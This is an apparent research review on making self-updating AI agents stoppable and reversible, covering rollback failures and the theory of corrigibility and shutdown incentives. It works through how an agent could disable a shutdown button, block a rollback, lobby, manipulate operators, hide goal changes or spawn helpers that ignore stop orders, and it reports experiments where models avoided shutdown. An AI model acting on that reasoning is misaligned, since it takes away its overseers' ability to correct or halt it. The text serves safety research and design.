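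A rollback may leave external effects in place and can add to them. If an agent made a payment on Wednesday and is then restored from Monday's copy, that copy has no record of the payment and may make it again. *Always-On Agents* explains that a restored agent often words its requests slightly differently, so the receiving service may treat a repeated payment as new. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before an update goes live and applying stricter controls to them.

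A rollback can avoid all six failures and still remove changes that the operators wanted to keep. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes a test in which a system makes one change and then a second, legitimate one, and the task is to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 trials because an old snapshot cannot contain a later change. An assessor should therefore ask whether the requirement is to return to an earlier state or to undo a specific update.

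### Updates that remove the ability to roll back

An update can also break the rollback mechanism. Qin and colleagues call this recovery degradation, meaning that if the new version fails, the system can no longer roll back, switch to a substitute or stop safely in the way its operators expect.

One example is an upgraded grasping skill that succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. Each grip stays below the force limit and the check is optional, so a monitor that evaluates one action at a time detects no violation. But the rollback procedure depends on the alignment check that the upgraded skill skips.

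Qin and colleagues propose testing for recoverability before an update goes live. This check covers whether the old version will still load, whether the substitutes still work and whether the monitor can still recognise known signs of failure. They estimate that without the check, the share of successful rollbacks would fall from 79.6% to 58.3%, while the robot's task success would barely change, from 67.7% to 67.5%. They calculated these effects from records of the full system and did not separately run the system without the check. If the estimate is right, a check based only on task scores would miss nearly all of the damage.

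Carlucci and colleagues address the same danger for a whole deployment, including its staff and infrastructure. One of their eight hazards is a deployment with dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown. They derive three constraints from it. SC-8a prohibits such dependencies. If one arises anyway, SC-8b requires the deployment to detect it and restore the ability to roll back and shut down safely before the AI system may continue with safety-relevant actions. Once the inability to stop or roll back has caused losses, SC-8c requires operators to isolate the AI system by other means, such as cutting its network access, and to redesign the deployment before using it again.

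Under SC-8b, losing the ability to stop or roll back is a failure even if nobody needs to do either at the time. If Tuesday's update converts the coding agent's memory to a format that Monday's version cannot read, the agent should do no safety-relevant work until the operators can convert the memory back. The constraint does not specify how to detect such a problem, which may show no symptoms in normal use. Regular rehearsals are one way to find it, and Lonkar similarly recommends making rollback a tested procedure instead of an informal instruction to restore an old prompt.

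### Signs and evidence

The evidence in this table rules out a failure only under the conditions the assessor tested. An assessor should collect it again after any update that could affect the result.

| Failure | Visible sign | Evidence that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not obey | Activity continues somewhere after a stop order | Repeated stop drills at varied moments, with checks on every server and helper process |
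| The human cannot judge when to stop | Operators learn of harm from outsiders | Operators catch planted faults using only their usual information |
| Stopping is unsafe, or harm continues afterwards | Damage or outages follow the halt | Drills that halt work midway and end in a safe state, with people able to take over |
| The stop comes too late | The harm is complete before the order arrives | Measured time from detection to halt is shorter than the time needed to cause harm |
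| The person present cannot stop it | Someone sees the danger but lacks an account or permission | Trials in which the people likely to be present halt the system |
| The system resists or hides evidence | Altered stop controls, disabled monitors or gaps in logs | Stops that work through controls, and logs held in places, that the agent cannot change |
| The agent drifts | Many acceptable steps lead away from the task | Monitors catch planted drift over long runs |
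| Nobody uses the stop | An alarm or rule breach with no stop order | Unannounced drills in which staff stop the system when the rules require it |
| Somebody stops it without cause | A halt with no valid order or reason | Tests in which the system rejects impostors, and a low measured rate of false stops |
| Somebody relaxes a stop condition | The limit changes after a bad result | Dated records showing that the limit came before the result |
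| Nothing usable to restore | Missing files, tools or data formats | A saved copy starts and runs in a clean environment |
| Restoration fails | Errors, or traces of the newer version | Repeated rollback drills that compare the full restored state with the checkpoint |
| The record disagrees with the live state | The logged version differs from the one that responds | Direct checks of every running copy against the audit trail |
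| The restored version fails current checks | New tests fail, or outside services reject its requests | The restored version passes today's checks before it goes live |
| Influence survives in descendants | The old fault reappears in another skill, model or agent | A complete list of descendants, each of which passes tests for the fault |
| External effects remain | Unreversed or duplicate payments, messages or deletions | Every logged external action matches the outside system's records, and operators have reversed or compensated for harmful ones |
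| Recovery degradation | Often none until somebody attempts a rollback | A successful trial rollback from the new version before it goes live, repeated at intervals |

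## Why a goal-directed agent may resist being stopped or reverted

The AI system itself resists a stop in only one of Perez's six scenarios. The theory of corrigibility, which is mostly about this case, starts from the observation that an agent will usually achieve less of its goal, whatever the goal is, if somebody switches it off. The agent therefore has a reason to keep running even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving, and it may try to avoid a rollback for much the same reason. How far this applies to real systems depends on several assumptions, some of them disputed.

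### The corrigibility conditions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the idea and gave four conditions. A corrigible agent must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them
3. tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault
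4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself

Under the fourth condition, a corrigible agent may create other agents only if they are corrigible too. This condition matters most for a self-updating system, because every committed update produces a successor. A coding agent fails this condition if it halts on request but writes a helper program that ignores stop orders.

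Soares and colleagues then study a simpler problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. They look for a function that makes the agent shut down when somebody presses the button and pursue its normal goal otherwise. The function must also give the agent no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and lead it to build successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. They find no function that meets all of these requirements.

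The last two requirements conflict. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and it would take an extra hour to make the machines halt safely on a stop order. An agent that pursues its normal goal as if the shutdown button did not exist will not do this extra work, because it does not advance that goal. But an agent that must preserve the shutdown function above all else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Soares and colleagues do not settle how much effort an agent should put into preserving the function.

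Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a more general negative result about agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. No single reward function meets all five requirements across the class of problems in which the agent earns nothing after shutdown, some outcomes that people consider catastrophic earn a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. A particular system may lack these features, so the result does not show that every reward-maximising agent will resist being stopped.

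### The shutdown incentive in numbers

Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to being shut down first. It expects a 30% chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. It can disable the button, but doing so would subtract 1 from the value it gets.

Comply: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Disable: 10 − 1 = 9

An agent that maximises expected value disables its shutdown button whenever p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance of a shutdown, V is the value it would lose in a shutdown, and c is the value it would lose by disabling the button. For example, if p is 30%, V is 10 and c is 1, then p × V is 3 and the agent disables the button. Operators could change this choice by making the button harder to disable, so that c rises above 3. The choice would also change if p fell below 10%. Because p × V rises with p, the incentive to resist is strongest when people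 are most likely to use the button.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down can make it comply, but too large a reward gives it a reason to cause its own shutdown. If it values a shutdown at s, complying is worth 7 + 0.3s, which is more than 9 when s is above about 6.7. If it can guarantee that the button is pressed by giving up 1 unit of value, it will do so once s is above about 11.4. Soares and colleagues prove that a reward can be too low or too high in this way, and they warn that an agent unable to reach the button might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

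The safe range for the shutdown reward shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering. At a loss of 0.1, the range runs only from about 9.7 to 10.1. It also moves while the agent works. If the agent discovers halfway through that the task is worth 20, a shutdown reward of 10 is too low and the agent disables the button.

### Why rollback raises the same problem

A rollback may restore a version that pursues a different goal from the current one. The current version's incentive to resist depends on how much of its own goal the restored version would achieve. Suppose today's version values the results of its own continued operation at 10 and the results of running Monday's version at 4, and there is a 30% chance that operators will restore Monday's version. If the agent allows the rollback, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Blocking the rollback keeps today's version running but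 reduces the value by 1, to 9, so the agent blocks it. It would allow the rollback if it valued the results of running Monday's version at more than about 6.7.

An agent has little reason to resist being rolled back to an earlier version with the same goal and similar abilities. The incentive to resist is strongest when an update has changed the agent's goal, which is also when operators most need the rollback. An agent might also resist returning to a version that shares its goal but is much less capable.

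Soares and colleagues make this argument about any change of goal. If an agent that maximises U learns that its programmers meant it to maximise U*, it still has an incentive to prevent the change, because the change scores badly under U. The agent may also hide the discrepancy, and in an extreme case it could behave as if it maximised U* until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Such an agent could pass the checks that define a known-good state. Arbital's reference article *Utility indifference* uses the term "switch problem" for the underlying task of building an agent that changes its utility function when somebody presses a button, keeps that mechanism when it modifies itself, and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press.

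*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent whose reward changes when people press a button. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Before the press, it earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the press, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. The agent can also build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press.

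When one act of lobbying could delay the button press by two steps, the agent lobbied every other step once the press was near, and nobody pressed the button before the run ended. When its influence was weaker, it delayed the press and then switched to electric cars as instructed. An assessor who tested only its response to the button would have judged it obedient. In one setting, Holtman removed the lobbying by raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2. When the reward was 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

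### When an agent protects its present goal

An agent that can rewrite its own goal does not necessarily want to keep the one it has. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment.
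- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal, but predicts its behaviour as if modifying itself would change nothing.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present goal and correctly predicts how a modified version would behave.

Their example is an agent that earns rewards between 0 and 1 for playing chess. A bug in the text interface lets it replace its goal with one that always returns 1. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the hedonistic agent values this change at 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10, the highest possible total. It makes the change, and then only needs to ensure that nobody restores the old goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its future self would stop trying to win, so it leaves its goal alone.

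Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal starting policy (its rule for choosing actions) will modify itself only in ways that are harmless by the standard of its original goal. Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but assumed that the agent changes itself only for a definite gain. The later proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

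A realistic agent would therefore not drift from its goal through its own updates, which is desirable in a self-updating system. But if its designers specified the goal wrongly, Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist the designers' attempts to correct it. They also expect it to switch off any learning process that would later alter its goal. The theorem does not cover resistance to designers, because the model includes only changes the agent makes to itself, and in a rollback somebody else makes the change.

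### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reaches similar conclusions for a wider class of agents. Its theorems concern preferences between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and between lotteries (which give each possible trajectory a probability).

In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem has six premises:

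- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: it thinks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it expects to follow.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: it does not mind, in itself, whether it has interfered with the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: it does not mind if probability moves between prospects that it values equally.
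- Transitivity: if it rates X at least as highly as Y, and Y at least as highly as Z, it rates X at least as highly as Z.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the button pressed.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this conclusion, but the Second Theorem shows that it is hard for an agent to stay neutral. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means the agent can compare any two lotteries, so if it prefers neither, it values them equally. Given these assumptions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, it prefers to Y anything it prefers to X.

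Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those with more facts, so it can be neutral between each short run and at most one long run. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, and each preference may give it a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

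The Third Theorem suggests that the time or computing power usually needed to interfere with shutdown will often not deter an agent. Its premises are Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and Pareto Indifference. Pareto Indifference means that the agent values two trajectories equally if they have the same results at every step and the same time of shutdown. The theorem applies wherever the agent is patient, meaning that it would accept a worse result now for a better one later. In those cases, the agent is also willing to accept a worse result now to prevent or cause a later shutdown.

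Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down at the second step and running through it without discovering anything. By Transitivity, it would give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second and discover 101 facts then.

The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to prevent the shutdown. If a fact at the next step is worth γ facts now, the agent will sacrifice up to 101γ facts, which is about 90 if γ is 0.9 and 40 if γ is 0.4. Designers could make the agent less patient, but it would then also neglect work whose benefits come later. Thornley proves that even a minimally patient agent will give something up to interfere with shutdown in some cases.

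An agent that violates one of the premises might avoid the problem, so Thornley suggests that designers look for a premise to give up. He found no premise that a useful agent could clearly violate while remaining easy to stop, but he considers giving up Completeness worth exploring.

Another option is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers penalised. It could still mislead people, build a decoy button or create a copy of itself that does not respond to the real one. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an opportunity larger than any the agent met in training. Soares and colleagues object similarly to penalties for deception, because they give an agent a reason to search for methods the penalty does not cover.

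### The case against catastrophic resistance

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not dispute Thornley's proofs but argues that people infer too much from them. He restates the problem as one of designing an agent that:

- shuts down in circumstances C when somebody asks it to
- does not try to prevent such requests in circumstances C
- otherwise pursues its goals competently

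This version allows the agent to encourage a shutdown, which may be desirable if its actions would otherwise be disastrous. Thorstad then limits C to circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He concludes that the existing arguments do not show that such an agent is difficult to design.

The general argument that agents will preserve themselves needs extra assumptions. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would set back many goals. Showing that survival helps with one goal therefore does not show that the agent will pursue survival overall.

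Thorstad also denies that a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) is evidence of catastrophic resistance. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that favour staying on, by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. With enough of these states, shutdown becomes very unlikely. Thorstad replies that trained models carry lessons over to new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

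Thorstad objects to Thornley's argument on the grounds that an agent's preferences can depend on whether someone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what he finds on a walk than drop it, but he prefers to drop it once told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. If it cares about people's wishes, it will care whether it interferes with the shutdown button after a request, which violates Thornley's third premise.

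A shutdown request is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose that, in the example with the task worth 10, the agent concludes from a shutdown request that continuing has a probability q of causing a disaster it values at −100. Disabling the button is then worth 10(1 − q) − 100q − 1 = 9 − 110q, and shutting down is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to shut down if q is above about 8%.

The best reply is that this works only if the agent's values and beliefs are roughly right, and people most need to stop an agent when its values or beliefs are wrong. If a design error led the agent to value the disaster at −10, disabling the button would be worth 9 − 20q, and the agent would resist unless it thought the disaster at least 45% likely. Thorstad offers agents that learn what people value as one standard solution. These agents have an incentive to follow a shutdown instruction if it tells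 them something about which actions are valuable, but Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes this incentive. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), even an assistant that shares the human's goal can have a reason to avoid shutdown if it has information that the human lacks.

Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He says its defenders would have to show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. Carey's examples show that such a failure is possible but not that it is likely, so Thorstad is right that the theorems do not establish catastrophic resistance.

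However, people who build or assess self-updating systems also need to consider failures that do not threaten anyone's survival. An agent that resists being stopped while selling an investor's holdings has failed the stoppability requirement. Thorstad also explicitly sets aside the conditions about repairing safety measures and preserving control as the system changes, so his critique does not address the fourth corrigibility condition. His argument relies on the agent's concern for people's requests, which an update could weaken.

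He also warns that remedies for the shutdown problem can make agents less useful, a loss known as a safety tax. For example, an agent trained to be neutral about how long it runs may pass up benefits that take more time to achieve.

### Which premises describe present language-model agents

Language-model agents do not normally calculate expected utilities, but Thornley's theorems require only that an agent act as if it had the relevant preferences. Some of the theorems' premises fit current agents better than others.

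| Premise | Fit with present language-model agents |
|---|---|
| The agent can recognise and interfere with a stop | Good for agents that can run commands and edit files, unless their permissions prevent it; poor for a model that only answers questions |
| It thinks at least one step ahead | Good within a task |
| It is patient | Good within a task; across tasks, it depends on what the agent stores |
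| It does not mind interfering with the button, even after a request | Poor for most models, since clear instructions change their behaviour |
| Its preferences are complete and consistent | Unknown |
| It foresees how an update will change its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal | Doubtful for agents that store whatever earned a high score |

The best evidence on how models respond to requests to allow shutdown comes from models released in 2025, so newer models need their own tests. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models usually avoided the shutdown and carried on. An instruction to allow the shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of them, but not in the third, Grok 4. In a follow-up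 by Google DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions eliminated it in all three models they tested.

These results look more like an attempt to finish the assigned task than a desire to survive. The agent in the worked example also has no desire to survive, and disables the button because it values the finished task. The basic argument therefore predicts this kind of resistance when nobody has told the agent that stopping takes priority. The effect of clear instructions supports Thorstad's point about conditional preferences, though Grok 4's behaviour shows that developers cannot assume every model will respond to such instructions.

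Everitt and colleagues' results are harder to apply. A coding agent that saves a workaround because the workaround earned a high score may not predict how the saved skill will affect its later choices. If so, it is closer to their ignorant agent than to their realistic one, and more likely to change its goal by accident than to defend it. Agents that can reason about their own updates would be closer to the realistic agent.

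Stored state also affects how far ahead an agent can act on a plan. An agent that keeps nothing between sessions cannot easily prepare in one session to avoid a stop in the next. An agent that can write notes, skills or code for later versions to use can accept a loss today for a gain many updates later, which is the kind of trade the Third Theorem describes.

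## Design proposals for agents that accept stopping and reversal

A designer can try to remove an agent's incentive to resist by changing its rewards, its learning algorithm or its preferences. Researchers have developed six main proposals and tried two of them on language models, but most of the evidence consists of proofs about simplified agents.

Most of the proposals concern shutdown, but they also matter for rollback. Carey and Everitt note that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down, so operators who can reliably stop an agent can usually restore an earlier version.

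The earlier worked example is a useful test for these designs. The task is worth 10, the chance of shutdown is 30%, and disabling the shutdown button carries a penalty of 1, so an ordinary agent disables it.

### Utility indifference

Under utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, designers compensate the agent for a shutdown with exactly the reward it misses. In slightly simplified notation, the agent maximises

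E[H × Rᴺ + (1 − H) × (Rˢ + f)],  where f = E[Rᴺ | H = 1] − E[Rˢ | H = 0]

H is 0 if the human asks for a shutdown and 1 otherwise. Rᴺ is the reward for the normal task, Rˢ is the reward for shutting down, and f is the compensation.

In the example, the compensation f is 10. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0 + 10) = 10, and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. The compensation changes with the agent's expectations, unlike a fixed reward, so f rises to 20 if the agent discovers that the task is worth 20. Designers could treat a rollback the same way. If the agent values its own continued operation at 10 and the results of running Monday's version at 4, a compensation of 6 removes its reason to block the rollback.

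However, an indifferent agent will not give up any value to keep the button. If the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the value the agent expects from 10 to 9.9, the agent leaves it broken. If using the button's parts for something else would raise that value to 10.1, the agent removes the button. Carey considers such small gains as realistic as small losses. Designers could raise the compensation to 10.1 to match, but the agent would then have no reason to choose either option. Telling it to defer to the human whenever it is indifferent would make it defer on every decision that affects the chance of a shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

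Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference works under four conditions:

- An agent that plans as if no shutdown request will come still leaves the human able to recognise when to make one.
- Whatever such an agent does first, it can still shut down afterwards, along with any subagents.
- Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the human will ask for a shutdown and some chance that she will not.
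- Shutting down never leaves the human below the acceptable level on average.

The first two conditions assume much of what a designer would want to prove. Even when all four hold, the proof doesn't cover requests made in situations where the human normally wouldn't make one. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, the agent earns more reward by manipulating its operator, who then sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she would have wanted. The agent obeys every request it receives, but the operator's average outcome is −0.25.

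Jessica Taylor's variant from 2016, causal indifference, solves the problem of the missing button. The agent maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)]

An agent designed with causal indifference scores each plan once as if nobody will ask for a shutdown and once as if somebody will, and ignores its own influence on whether anyone asks. Suppose that failing to shut down after a request carries a penalty of 100. A plan that keeps the button scores 10 + 0 = 10, and a plan that removes it scores 10.1 − 100 = −89.9, so the agent keeps the button. For the same reason, it avoids creating helper programs that ignore stop orders. This makes causal indifference the better choice for a self-updating system, since any update could remove the system's ability to stop. But it gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed, and it also fails in Carey and Everitt's manipulation example.

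### Safely interruptible learning

An agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning algorithms that do not produce this behaviour.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long route worth 8. On 30% of trips by the short route, operators override the robot halfway and send it back to the depot, which is worth 0. The operators want the robot to accept the override but keep choosing the short route.

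Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in situation s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × maxₐ Q(s′, a)
Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action the robot takes there. The discount factor γ sets how much the next step counts, and is 1 in this example. When operators override the robot, a′ is "return to depot". Sarsa includes the overridden trips in its average and values the short route at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the robot learns to take the long route. Q-learning uses the best action available at the halfway point, which is still "continue", so its estimate stays at 10 and the robot keeps using the short route.

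Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Operators must still let the robot finish often enough for it to learn the value of continuing.

The result depends on how the interruption appears to the algorithm. If operators cut the power instead of overriding the action, the robot records that "continue" sometimes leads to nothing, and Q-learning also values the short route at 7. Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the method requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. It therefore does not suit a coding agent that can read its own code and anticipate a stop order. According to Nayebi, the method also does not ensure that the agent is honest or that its successors inherit the property.

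A self-updating agent can learn from interruptions in other ways, whatever algorithm trained its weights. For example, it might save a note that a task failed because an operator was watching. Developers who train a model on its past runs have to decide how to score a run that somebody stopped. If they count it as a failure, the model may learn to avoid being stopped. If they discard it, the model may learn to provoke a stop on tasks it is likely to fail, much as Composer learned to make invalid tool calls when Cursor discarded those examples. Developers could instead credit the run with what it would probably have achieved, which would be the equivalent of Q-learning's solution.

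### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent that wants what its user wants, but is unsure what that is, can have a reason to leave the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed this with the off-switch game, in which a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or defer to a human, who then allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

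Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better because the human allows the action only when it is good. If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. Acting without asking is worth more to the robot when e is above 40%.

More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p and the human errs with probability e, deferring beats acting by 10 × (1 − p − e). The robot therefore defers only if the human's error rate is lower than its own probability of being wrong. With a human who errs 5% of the time, a robot that is 60% sure defers, but one that is 96% sure does not. A self-updating system that learns its users' preferences from every session could lose its incentive to defer as it becomes more certain, even if it learns correctly. Rolling it back would restore its earlier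 uncertainty, but by then it might have the same reason to ignore a rollback order as a stop order.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove similar results for a robot that learns from a person's stated preferences. If the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A model that outputs a single best guess does not represent this uncertainty.

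Benavoli and colleagues also identify a problem with how developers collect preferences. Developers usually ask people which of two answers is better, even when the people cannot compare them. Someone forced to choose in such a case may choose differently the next time, which looks like a mistake. In the example, this raises the robot's estimate of e and makes the robot less willing to defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot needs a way to represent that a person has no preference between two options.

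Carey's more serious objection is that the agent may be uncertain about the wrong things. In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The two values are equally likely, and the human knows which is correct. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty system therefore values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends and whatever it learns about the human's wishes.

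The faulty system causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty system ignores it.

Carey then hard-codes the system to shut down when instructed, whatever it believes about the human's values. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the system can find a course of action in which the shutdown instruction does not work, a faulty version takes it, and the expected value is negative again. Carey therefore argues for stop mechanisms that depend only on a small verified module, and calls the theorems about uncertain agents "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

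A wrong belief about the operator can do similar damage. In an example by Carey and Everitt, an agent gains slightly by distorting its operator's reports and then working out what she meant. If it is wrong about how the distortion works, the average outcome drops to −2/3. An agent that left the reports alone and obeyed them would achieve +2/3 in either case.

### No preference about when to stop

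Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two prospects. Designers would train the agent to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent prefers a short run in which it discovers five facts to a short run in which it discovers four, but has no preference between any short run and any long one.

Having no preference is different from valuing two options equally. If the agent valued a short run and a long run equally, one extra fact in the long run would make it prefer the long run. With POST, it would still have no preference. Cullen and colleagues explain that POST and some other conditions together imply that the agent never accepts a loss to make one run length more likely than another. In the worked example, disabling the button reduces the value of a full-length run from 10 to 9. The agent prefers the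 better of two runs of the same length, and the higher chance of a full-length run does not make up for the loss, so it leaves the button alone. However, POST gives the agent no reason to refuse a gain. If disabling the button raised the value of a full-length run to 10.1, the agent might disable it, as an indifferent agent would.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents, which they call DReST. It reduces the agent's reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the agent does best by varying the length at random and performing well within each run. Two scores measure the result:

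Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins in runs of length l) / (most coins obtainable at length l)

Pr(l) is the probability that the agent chooses a run of length l, and the coins are the rewards in a simple grid game. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each length half the time has a Neutrality of 1, while an agent that chooses the longer run 90% of the time has a Neutrality of about 0.47.

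In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the training from small grid games to neural networks and to two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. They then tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting, where a model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
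| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The much better results in the second row apply only if the system always takes the model's most likely choice. If it instead chooses at random according to the model's probabilities, the first row applies, and the trained models would still interfere in roughly a quarter of cases, which is too often for a safety requirement.

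Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten, an ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects ten coins. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 5.5 coins, but still gets a perfect Usefulness score of 1 because the score compares agents only at the same run length. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long run increases. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their Usefulness score differs from ordinary usefulness. Hudson adds that a neutral agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as certain, so it may still prepare for that case after receiving the order.

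POST also does not cover every rollback. If operators replace the running version without ending the run, the run's length does not change, so the agent may have a preference about the replacement. An agent that values its own results at 10 and those of Monday's version at 4 could give up 1 unit of value to prevent the rollback. Operators can reduce this problem by shutting the agent down completely and starting the old version as a new run. Later updates may also undo the training, since an ordinary reward for finishing tasks encourages longer runs whenever they earn more reward.

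### Ranked objectives

Nayebi's negative result about single reward functions shows why a designer might use several. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. An agent can then earn at most 10 without altering its reward, and a shutdown is worth 0. If the agent can raise its reward to 2.1 per step, tampering is worth 21, so it prefers tampering to either earning ordinary rewards or being shut down.

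Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down
2. Switch access: a penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch will work
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise
4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved
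5. Task performance: a score between −B and B

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights differ enough that no task result can make up for a failure of deference, truthfulness or low impact. For example, if B is 10 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, the weights 90, 60, 50, 45 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits for approval then scores at least 90 − 50 − 45 − 10 = −15, while one that acts without approval scores at most −90 + 50 + 10 = −30, so waiting always scores higher.

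This guarantee depends on the limit B. If an update let the task score reach 100, acting without approval could score as much as 60. Designers of a self-updating system would therefore have to keep the weights and the limit where no update can change them.

The scores must also be very accurate. In practice, an agent would learn them from data. Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure is at most a constant times the combined error in learning and planning. With the weights above, the constant is about 0.5, so guaranteeing a chance below 5% requires a combined error below about 0.1 on a total score that can reach 150.

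The agent asks for approval before every action, which is slow and protects people only if they pay attention. Nayebi gives an example in which the agent meets the conditions for corrigibility and still makes the human worse off. The human approves everything, and the agent's actions are worth −2, although shutting down would have been worth −1.

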